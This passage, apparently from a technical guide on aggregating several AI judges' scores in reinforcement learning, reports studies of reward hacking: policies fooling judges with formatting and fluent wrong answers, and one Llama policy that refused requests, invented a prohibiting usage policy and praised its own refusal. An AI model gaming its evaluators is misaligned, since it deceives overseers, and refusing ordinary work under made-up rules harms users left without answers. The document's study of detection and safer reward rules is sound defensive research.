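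Three curves plotted from the log are useful: each evaluator's share of the total weight, the weighting premium (the reward minus the plain mean of the scores), and the gap between a response's highest score and the median of the others. Using the median helps when two evaluators share a weakness. If five evaluators give an exploit 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the highest score is only 0.05 above the second highest but 0.85 above the median of the other four.

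Batch averages can hide an exploit that works on only a few prompts. If 5% of responses earn the running example's premium of 0.425 and the rest earn none, the average premium is about 0.02, but the 99th percentile is 0.425. Plotting high percentiles alongside the average helps reveal such an exploit, as does plotting each topic separately.

The developer should also plot a reference measure, such as accuracy on problems with known answers. This measure should use a fixed set of held-out prompts and be taken first before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), for example, the policy answered the same 100 problems twice every ten steps. Only the rise from step 0 counted as hacking, which excluded errors that the judge had made from the beginning.

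Accuracy on the training responses is a poor substitute for accuracy on held-out problems. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with judges that saw no reference answer. Accuracy on the training responses rose at first in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and judge. But on held-out problems, where the policy always chose the most likely next token, no combination gained more than 0.04 on average. In the four cases Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving its most likely answer. In one of them, accuracy rose by 0.23 on randomly sampled answers but by only 0.035 on the most likely ones, which is within the margin of error. Training on correct rewards had the same early effect, so this isn't a sign of exploitation, but it can make a run look more successful than it is.

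### Two runs in which the reward rises

Suppose three judges score responses from 0 to 1, and the reward uses softmax weights with a small temperature. Two training runs start from the same policy. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Average over all responses | Start | End of run A | End of run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Second judge | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Third judge | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
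| Combined reward | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Plain mean of the judges | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Weighting premium | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| First judge's share of the weight | 41% | 95% | 58% |
| First judge minus median of the others | 0.035 | 0.385 | 0.12 |
| Reference measure | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Run A ends with the higher reward, and its plain mean also rises, so a problem would not show up in either number. The premium, the first judge's share of the weight and the gap rise in both runs, but much more in run A. This larger rise is a good reason to investigate run A, but it doesn't prove exploitation. The other two judges' scores separate the runs more clearly, because they fall in run A and rise in run B.

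Even these scores aren't enough to tell whether there is a problem. If the reference measure in run A had risen to 0.70 and everything else had stayed the same, the first judge would be a specialist that recognizes an improvement the others miss, and the rule would have worked as intended. If the reference measure in run B had fallen to 0.49, all three judges would share an error, and no other row of the table would show it.

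When a judge's weight grows because of real expertise, it often grows more on some topics than others. If the first judge is good at contract law, its weight should grow on questions about contracts. If its weight grows just as much on questions about cooking, the policy has more likely learned to produce something that this judge overrates on every topic.

### Scoring responses with different weights

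The swap test measures how much reward comes from fitting the weights to individual responses. It scores each response with the weights of another response to the same prompt and records the loss. This is the check for mavericks from the previous section, averaged over a group and repeated throughout training. Over all pairs of different responses in a group, the average loss is exactly

Cov(w₁, s₁) + … + Cov(w_J, s_J),

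where each covariance runs over the responses in the group (dividing by their number minus one). The loss is large if evaluators get more weight on the same responses that they score highly.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains only copies of the good response and the exploit from the running example, with softmax weights at τ = 0.5. As before, swapping their weights lowers the exploit's reward from 0.82 to 0.525 and leaves the good response's reward at 0.7.

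| Exploits among eight responses | Average loss in the swap test | Average loss with the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.29 |

The swap test gives the same result whether one or seven of the eight responses are exploits. When all eight are exploits, they have identical weights, so swapping changes nothing and the loss is zero. Like the maverick index, the test cannot detect an exploit that every response uses.

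To avoid this problem, the developer can average the weights over the starting policy's responses to each prompt before training, and save the averages. In this example, the saved weights are nearly equal because only 1% of those responses are exploits. The loss computed with these weights, shown in the last column, keeps growing as the exploit spreads.

The same thing happens in the two invented runs. At the end of run A, the three judges have 95%, 3% and 2% of the weight. Multiplying these shares by the judges' average scores gives 0.90, which equals the reward, so the swap test finds almost no loss. In run B the shares are 58%, 24% and 18%, the product is 0.75, and the loss is 0.04. A developer who relied on the swap test alone would worry about the wrong run. With the starting shares of 41%, 34% and 25%, run A earns 0.70 instead of 0.90, and run B earns 0.73 instead of 0.79. (These calculations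 treat all prompts as alike.)

If the judges themselves change during training, the developer also needs frozen copies of them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which trained models by self-play, kept a frozen copy of the starting judge. The judge used during self-play eventually passed 94% of the answers to a set of school mathematics problems, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. After one round of training, a 4-billion-parameter model had become better at making wrong answers look right. The frozen judge accepted 89% of its wrong answers, up from 65%, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed.

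Another check is to score the responses with every evaluator except the favored one. The mean score from the other two evaluators falls from 0.565 to 0.535 in run A and rises to 0.68 in run B. This check raises a false alarm if the favored evaluator is the only competent one.

A control run can show what the policy would have learned under another rule, which re-scoring can't. It should use the same starting policy, prompts and number of steps, but fixed weights. As in the selection test, a drop in the reference measure that occurs only with response-dependent weights suggests that those weights caused it, while a drop in both runs suggests that the evaluators did. Gupta and Joshi report that the random seed alone can determine whether a run collapses, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. The two rules may also change the policy at different speeds, so the developer should compare the runs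 at equal KL divergence as well as at equal steps.

Where correct rewards exist, a control run that uses them shows what the training method can achieve. Wang repeated the mathematics training with a reward for right answers. The larger policy's held-out accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judges caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which is within the margin of error, so its lack of progress under the judges may have had another cause.

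### A run that fooled GPT-4o

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit discovered by accident. The project trained four models with each of four reward mixtures. In one of the 16 runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o checking its answers against the known ones. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o judged roughly 5% of this model's answers correct on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Within a few hundred more steps, the figure jumped to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other runs.

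SimpleQA wasn't part of the training, but GPT-4o graded it too, so using new questions didn't protect against a weakness in the judge. Su searched the responses for the known answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the answer. Among those judged correct, 85% didn't contain it. The untrained model's responses contained the answer 8.0% of the time, so training had not made the model more knowledgeable. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, which contradicts its own table. The post also doesn't explain why the sample's 31.3% is so far below 95%.

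Random grading errors could not explain the result, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same grades five times in a row. The responses had acquired headers, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of "key context". To test whether this style mattered, Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content. The share judged correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, for example from 5.3% to 17.3% for the untrained model on SimpleQA. Attributing this rise to style assumes that GPT-4o didn't also correct some answers while reformatting them.

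Results for the exploiting model were less consistent. Reformatting by GPT-4o raised its share by 10 points on SimpleQA and lowered it by 4 on HotpotQA, while reformatting by a newer model lowered it on both. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and never saw the problem again. The new prompt may be the reason, but the problem had appeared in only one run with the old prompt.

### Finding when the exploit began

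Once a developer knows that a run went wrong, the log can help find the last good checkpoint. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with deliberately added biases. The reward was a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a particular feature, such as praising one's own answer. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, with hacking starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

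With several evaluators, the weighting premium can replace the bonus. But a developer doesn't normally know which feature to count, so Wang and colleagues gave several detectors only the prompts, rubrics, responses and combined scores. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared early and late responses, guessed the shortcut, measured how common it was at different steps and estimated when it began. Its estimate was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other, where the shortcut spread gradually. Monitors that examined each step by itself missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

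Wang and colleagues compared how often successful and unsuccessful responses had each feature during the first 60 steps. Features more strongly associated with success tended to start spreading earlier. A developer reading early responses should therefore not ignore a habit just because good responses have it too.

### Judges kept out of training

If no exact answers exist, a developer can use a stronger judge as the reference measure. It is usually too expensive to grade every training response, but it can grade a fixed set of prompts at intervals. (Among evaluators for robots, too, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, find that cheaper and more frequent checks are less credible.)

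Yang and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the same responses to a separate set of prompts. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

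They looked at the direction of the two curves and ignored the size of the gap, since one judge may be stricter. A constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy changes, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited and how the responses had changed. Both suggested that the policy was relying on templates.

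*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used its panel of three judges to measure what the policy was learning at each stage of training. Every 25 steps, it collected the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
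|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians, confirmed the pattern. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. A developer with several training judges could calculate the exploitation rate separately for each, using the responses on which that judge had the most weight.

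The same work describes a signal that takes fewer resources and needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The signal is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these responses without the rubric, minus the same average with the rubric. This difference is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as with it. In four runs, the signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated that training should stop. But the signal can't detect a bad rubric, because it only measures progress toward following the rubric.

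Panel judges may also make the same mistakes as the training judge. In this work, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong new credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. One common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A shared rubric can also mislead the whole panel. For example, these judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric but the untrained one when they didn't.

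A policy can even learn to fool a judge that it never trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the reference judge's scores eventually fell while the smaller judges' scores approached the maximum. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose, so a developer who looked only at the curves would have thought the training had succeeded.

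Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found the same strategy throughout. The model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note approving of the refusal, which made the responses useless. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, without success.

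The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small Llama model above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86%. Policies built on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

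The reference judge was not really independent in this experiment, because the smaller judges had learned from its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without access to that reasoning. Policies trained against these judges no longer scored well with the reference judge, so the hacking was visible again in its scores. A held-out judge is therefore safer if the training judges have not learned from it. This doesn't guarantee detection, since GPT-4.1 missed the hacking even though the training judges had not learned from it, although it and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI.

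Exploits transfer between some judges better than others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 0.48 to 0.57 after one round of self-play with a different model family, and a Gemma judge's rose from 0.76 to 0.92. Wang had a Llama judge score wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges of three sizes. The results are on a scale where 0 means no more acceptance of wrong answers than before training and 1 means full acceptance. Exploits of the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 with the two policies, and exploits of the larger ones scored 0.07 to 0.36. The answers that fooled the larger judges were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31. An exploit that works on a strong judge may therefore be more likely to fool the held-out judge.

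A general benchmark can miss damage that a specific test detects. Wang and colleagues gave one policy a bonus for praising itself. It scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

A held-out judge also becomes less useful each time a developer acts on its scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that monitoring measures come under optimization pressure when developers use them as penalties or to decide when to stop. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints by a held-out judge's score, for example, applies a small amount of optimization against that judge. The final evaluation should therefore use a measure that has not influenced any earlier decision.

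### When a good evaluator appears to get worse

A developer may also check the evaluators on new responses, then retrain or down-weight any whose accuracy has fallen. However, *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that measured accuracy can fall because the policy has improved.

Suppose a response succeeds only if both its format and its answer are right, and a verifier checks the format without ever making a mistake. One way to measure this verifier is to ask how often it scores a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. If a share q of the failed responses have the right format, the verifier ties on those and is right about the others, so the result is

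(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

In the mathematics experiment, q rose from 0.16 before training to 0.96 afterwards, because the policy had learned the format and nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers. A perfect format verifier's score would therefore fall from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The real verifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still recognized format errors with an accuracy of 0.995.

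Retraining the format verifier on new responses can do real harm when those responses contain almost no format errors to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each evaluator on the kind of failure it is meant to detect, and keeping such failures in its training data. Any rule that sets weights by recent accuracy is also risky, because it would gradually stop counting the format verifier's scores, and the policy could then abandon the format without losing reward.

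### What the evaluators' scores cannot reveal

Several checks in this section use only the evaluators' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that no such check can identify a shared error without further assumptions. They write each judge's score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. If h is any quantity that varies between responses and averages zero, adding it to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Everything calculated from the scores also stays the same, including the weights, the premium and the loss in the swap test, but the true qualities and the judges' shared error change.

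For example, suppose three judges all give a formatted answer 0.8 and a plain one 0.6. Those scores may be correct, or the plain answer may deserve 0.8 and the formatted one 0.6, with every judge overrating formatting by 0.2 and underrating plain text by 0.2. The judges agree perfectly in both cases, so their agreement can't distinguish them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the average score from four models rose while accuracy fell, and only checking against known answers revealed the problem.

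A reference measure supplies the missing information, but its own errors distort the result. The developer can calculate only the difference z − η₁, where z is the error in the panel's combined score and η₁ is the error in the reference. If these errors are independent and average zero, the mean square of this difference is Var(z) + Var(η₁), so noise in the reference looks just like an error that all the judges share.

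Afrin and Shihab remove this noise with a second reference, whose error is η₂. Multiplying the two differences and averaging gives

average of (z − η₁)(z − η₂) = Var(z),

because all the other products average zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single reference with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such references gave 0.623.

The two references have to make independent mistakes. If both overrate formatting and the judges don't, the references' shared error stays in the product and makes the judges look worse than they are. If the references and the judges all overrate formatting, the error cancels in both differences and the judges look better than they are. Two different kinds of reference, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, are therefore best.

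The method also needs a lot of data to give a useful guarantee. Afrin and Shihab tested it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt so that the prompt's offset cancelled. The typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was uninformative in all 855 settings. Because the allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

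Even finding two usable references is hard on open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared how two learned reward models from different families ranked responses. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the models tended to disagree about which open-ended responses were better.

Detecting a drop in quality during a run takes far less data than measuring the shared error. If experts accept or reject each response and their acceptance rate falls from 0.56 to 0.49, as in run A, the drop is twice its standard error with about 400 graded responses from the start of the run and 400 from the end.

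## Choosing a safer rule

For most panels, the best default is a plain mean of calibrated scores with fixed weights. More elaborate rules help in some situations, such as when one failure makes a response useless. Each option can be tested on the running example, where both judges give the good response 0.7 and the mediocre one 0.5. The lenient judge gives the exploit 0.95, and the strict judge gives it 0.1.

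### Putting the scores on a common scale

Calibration converts each evaluator's raw scores to a shared scale before the rule combines them. In the simplest version, which Afrin and Shihab use, the program subtracts the evaluator's average score from each raw score and divides the result by a measure of how spread out the scores are. Both figures come from responses held out from training, search and the final evaluation.

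Standardizing each evaluator's scores keeps one evaluator from dominating just because it uses larger numbers, but it doesn't stop an exploit. In the running example, the lenient judge's score for the exploit is 3.5 standard deviations above that judge's average. The good response scores only slightly more than one standard deviation above average with either judge, so the max rule still ranks the exploit first.

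Isotonic calibration corrects more but needs quality labels. It fits a curve from an evaluator's score to the measured quality, under the single condition that a higher score never means lower quality. With the true qualities assumed earlier (0.7, 0.5 and 0.1), the lenient judge's 0.95 ought to become 0.1, but the curve may not fall. The fit therefore pools the exploit with the good response and gives both their average quality, weighted by how common they are at the start:

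(0.39 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.1) / 0.40 = 0.685.

The strict judge's scores already match the true qualities. The exploit now scores 0.685 under the max rule, and the good response scores 0.7. At β = 0.05, the exploit's final share drops from 78.7% to 1.8%.

That is a large improvement for a step that leaves the weighting rule alone, but it relies on labels for the responses that get the highest scores. The curve also describes the starting policy. If the exploit becomes common, a 0.95 from the lenient judge means much lower quality than the curve predicts, and the developer has to refit it. (Replacing scores with ranks is cheaper, but Afrin and Shihab warn that ranks alone don't justify adding scores across judges. A second-place response may be almost as good as the winner or far worse.)

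Another option is to normalize within each group of responses, which requires no labels. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately across the responses to a prompt and then adds the results. This removes the prompt-specific zero points of reward models, but it also gives rare acceptances a large effective weight.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. If every response in a group fails a criterion, stretching their scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 gives the least bad failure full credit. Their method, RLR³, stretches scores to a maximum of 0.5 when no response in the group exceeds a threshold. The least bad failure still gets exactly 0.5, which a later step counts as partial satisfaction.

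GDPO has had mixed results. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on short Python problems with three tests each. A small Qwen model trained with GDPO passed all the tests on 36.5% of problems, compared with 42.5% when the reward was simply the share of tests passed. With a larger model, both methods reached 66.6%. Every test already returned 0 or 1, so there was no difference in scale to correct. Group normalization makes more sense when reward models use different scales, but even then, averages saved from the starting policy are safer because later responses can't change them.

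### Setting the weights before the response

Once the scores are comparable, the most effective change is to fix the weights before the policy generates any output. A sample that exploits a flaw in one judge then can't increase that judge's weight. The limit on overstatement during search, described earlier, applies only to fixed weights.

The weights need not be equal. If a developer knows the covariance matrix of the evaluators' errors, weights proportional to the row sums of its inverse minimize the variance of the combined error. For example, two evaluators with independent errors of variance 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

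If the errors of those two judges have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives the noisier judge a weight of −0.08. The policy would then earn more reward when that judge gave it a lower score, which would encourage reward hacking. If negative weights are ruled out, the noisier judge gets zero weight. Estimating the covariances also requires a reference measure. In an experiment described below, these weights didn't select clearly better responses than equal weights did, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point.

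Prompt-dependent weights suit a panel of specialists. A developer can learn from labeled data which evaluator to trust on each topic, then fix the weights. This approach fails when the right specialist depends on the response. A mistake in a topic's weights also affects every response on that topic. For example, if the lenient judge's learned weight on cooking questions exceeds 71%, the exploit ranks first on all of them.

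### Capping weights that follow the response

If the weights must depend on the response, capping them limits what a response can gain. In the running example, the exploit outscores the good response once the lenient judge's weight passes about 0.71. The table shows what happens when a max rule's weight on any one judge is capped and the other judge gets the rest.

| Largest weight allowed | Exploit's reward | Exploit's final share, β = 0.05 |
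|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (plain mean) | 0.525 | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 40% |
| 1 (max rule) | 0.95 | 78.7% |

A cap of 0.7 removes the exploit's lead over the good response, but the exploit still grows from 1% to 2.2% of responses because it scores much higher than the mediocre response, which is the most common one at the start. A stricter cap of 0.6 makes the exploit rarer than it was before training.

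The right cap depends on the exploit. If H and L are the exploit's high and low scores and G is the good response's reward, the cap has to stay below (G − L)/(H − L). For an exploit with scores of 1 and 0.4, this limit is 0.5, so only equal weights prevent it from overtaking the good response. The tests before training can supply realistic values for H and L. Economists limit benefit-of-the-doubt weights for a similar reason, and Cherchye and colleagues based their limits on expert opinions.

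An easy way to build a cap is to blend the response-dependent reward with the plain mean:

reward = (1 − m) · (plain mean) + m · (response-dependent reward).

Blending softmax weights with equal weights, with a share m on the softmax weights, shrinks the weighting premium to exactly m times its former size. With two judges, m = 0.2 limits each weight to 0.6. Under softmax weights alone, a better score from one judge can lower the reward, and the blend can fix this too. For the exploit at τ = 0.2, the reward's slope with respect to the strict judge's score was −0.045. With m = 0.2 it becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.045, or about +0.39, so the policy gets more reward for fixing the faults that lower the strict judge's score.

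Capping each judge's weight isn't enough if several judges have the same weakness. With a cap of 0.4, two fooled judges on a panel of five can still hold 80% of the weight. Judges built on the same underlying model should therefore have one cap on their combined weight.

### Mean, median, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

The next choice is which formula to use. The table below compares four formulas on a panel of five judges. The penalty formula subtracts half the variance of the five scores from their mean.

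| Response and its five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: 0.7 from all five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Excellent, but one judge can't follow it: 0.9 from four, 0.1 from one | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Exploit that fools one: 0.95 from one, 0.1 from four | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Exploit that fools three: 0.95 from three, 0.1 from two | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
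| Exploit that fools all: 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks these responses correctly until the exploit fools four judges. The median ignores any minority of judges, which is useful if the minority is wrong. It fails completely once three judges share a weakness, and with only two judges it equals the mean.

Using the minimum score protects against every exploit that at least one judge recognizes, but it also gives every judge a veto, including the most mistaken one. The excellent response earns 0.10, the same as the exploits. If one judge always gives the lowest score, the other four never affect the reward. If a judge gave every response zero, the policy would stop learning.

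The minimum is also a noisy measure when errors are only random. In the earlier example with four evaluators and 16 equally good candidates, selection accounted for an overstatement of about 0.9σ under the mean, 1.2σ under the minimum and 1.3σ under the max rule.

A penalty is a compromise whose strength the developer can adjust. Coste and colleagues use the formula

(mean of the scores) − λ · (variance of the scores),

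and they got their best results for choosing among candidates with λ = 0.5. For scores between 0 and 1, this is also the largest value that is always safe in one respect. The slope for judge j is (1/J) · [1 − 2λ(s_j − s̄)], where s̄ is the mean score. With a larger λ the slope can turn negative, and the policy then earns more if its most favorable judge likes the response less. On other scales the developer has to choose λ again, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

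In 2023, Coste and colleagues found evidence for using a more cautious rule than the mean. They compared the mean, the minimum and the penalty on groups of five small reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. In some experiments, they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With these noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when they used the mean to select from more candidates, up to 12,500. It did not fall when they used the minimum or the penalty.

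In policy training, neither cautious rule prevented the decline on its own, but each did with a KL coefficient of only 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. However, the reward models in a group differed only in their random seeds, so much of their disagreement probably came from chance, which is the kind of error these rules handle well.

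More recent comparisons show smaller differences between the rules. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models score 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used each of six rules to select one answer per problem.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models hidden causes of shared error | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
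| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights from the error covariances | 10.8% |

Three rules each got one more problem right than the mean did, but no rule differed from the mean by more than chance would explain. The best single model clearly overstated the quality of the selected answer more than the mean did, and every other rule except the covariance weights also overstated it more. Selecting with all five models instead of one also gave correct answers more often, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

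This test had little power to distinguish between the rules. The small model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and even a perfect selector would have scored about 37%. The test also used a fixed set of candidates, so no policy could learn an evaluator's weaknesses.

*EvoLM* does involve training, and its final model averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks with a single judge. With five judges, it averaged between 66.2% and 67.7% depending on how their scores were combined, including 67.3% with plain averaging. The combined score rewarded the model for writing useful rubrics, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about rewards for answers. Replacing the single judge with a larger one from the same family also lowered the average, to between 66.5% and 69.0%. A difference of two points may therefore reflect the choice of judges as much as the way of combining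 them.

These results justify starting with the mean. The minimum is worth its drawbacks when accepting a bad response is much worse than rejecting a good one, but only after the developer has checked how often each evaluator rejects good responses. The median needs at least three evaluators that fail in different ways. A penalty with a small λ is a modest change from the mean and a reasonable second choice.

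### How many votes a panel is worth

None of these formulas helps against an error that every judge makes, and judges' errors overlap more than their number suggests. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of their mean error contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

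A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges, a figure known as its effective size.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges. The formula gives them an effective size of 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. More judges of the same kind would add at most about 0.4 votes, because the effective size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Three judges with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 2.5 votes, more than these nine, at a third of the cost. A developer should therefore look for judges that make different mistakes before adding more judges.

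Effective size is an average, so it can obscure the cases that matter most. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. More than half of those shared mistakes involved the same wrong label, "contradiction". Training a policy against this panel could steer it toward such items, and the effective size measured before training would then be too high.

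A disagreement penalty addresses the wrong part of the judges' error. Each judge's error can be split into a part c that all judges share and an independent part u. Afrin and Shihab show that with J judges, the variance of the mean error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the average disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J. Disagreement therefore measures only the part that averaging already reduces. The penalty helps when one judge makes an occasional large error, as in the table of five judges, but it has no effect on c.

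Eisenstein and colleagues found this limit in 2023. Reward models that already differed before fine-tuning formed a better ensemble than models that differed only in their fine-tuning. But every member shared some errors, and policies exploited them under each method of combining the scores.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a result about averaging n reward models drawn at random from some source. As n grows, the true quality of the best policy for that average under a KL penalty approaches the quality of a policy trained on the average reward of the whole source. If the source is unbiased, the policy trained on its average reward is the ideal one. If the source's models share a bias, averaging more of them leads to a policy that exploits the bias.

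For example, suppose that 80% of available judges rate the exploit 0.95 and 20% rate it 0.1. One judge picked at random has a 20% chance of rejecting the exploit. A bigger panel makes the wrong result more likely, because the exploit's mean score will be close to 0.78 and a large panel will almost certainly rank it above the good response.

The error in the theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the constant multiplying it can be huge. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the constant is at most exp(40)/0.05, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore describes the limit that a growing panel approaches, but is little help in deciding how many judges are enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it on trained panels.

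*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes an example of such an error in training, in which the average score of four models kept rising while accuracy fell. The rule was somewhat cautious because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the models gave to "Yes", which gives low probabilities more weight than a plain mean does. For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.1, it is equivalent to a score of 0.31, compared with a plain mean of 0.525. The policy still found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

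Giving an evaluator known answers worked better than adding more evaluators. In a run with one evaluator, the researchers put the correct answer in its instructions for 10% of the training prompts, and accuracy stayed stable throughout long training. With 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. This may work partly because a log-probability has no lower limit, so a confident "No" on a few prompts can outweigh many small gains elsewhere. The experiment covered only school mathematics, but obtaining a few hundred reliable answers takes few resources compared with using a larger panel.

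### When nothing should make up for a failure

In the medical experiments described earlier, fixed weights let the policy make up for missing key advice by including minor items. Some requirements need a rule that prevents this.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduces ProRubric, a method that sorts the criteria for a prompt into two to five groups. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group's description ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit whatever else the response contains.

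The grouping changes how much the policy gains from improving on each criterion. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the decisive one 30% of the time, independently. Under a sum with equal weights, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward by a third of that increase. If all three criteria must be met, the increase is instead multiplied by the probability of meeting the other two. That multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the decisive criterion and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for each easy one, so most of the incentive is to improve on the decisive criterion, which the policy meets least often.

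The following results are for the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
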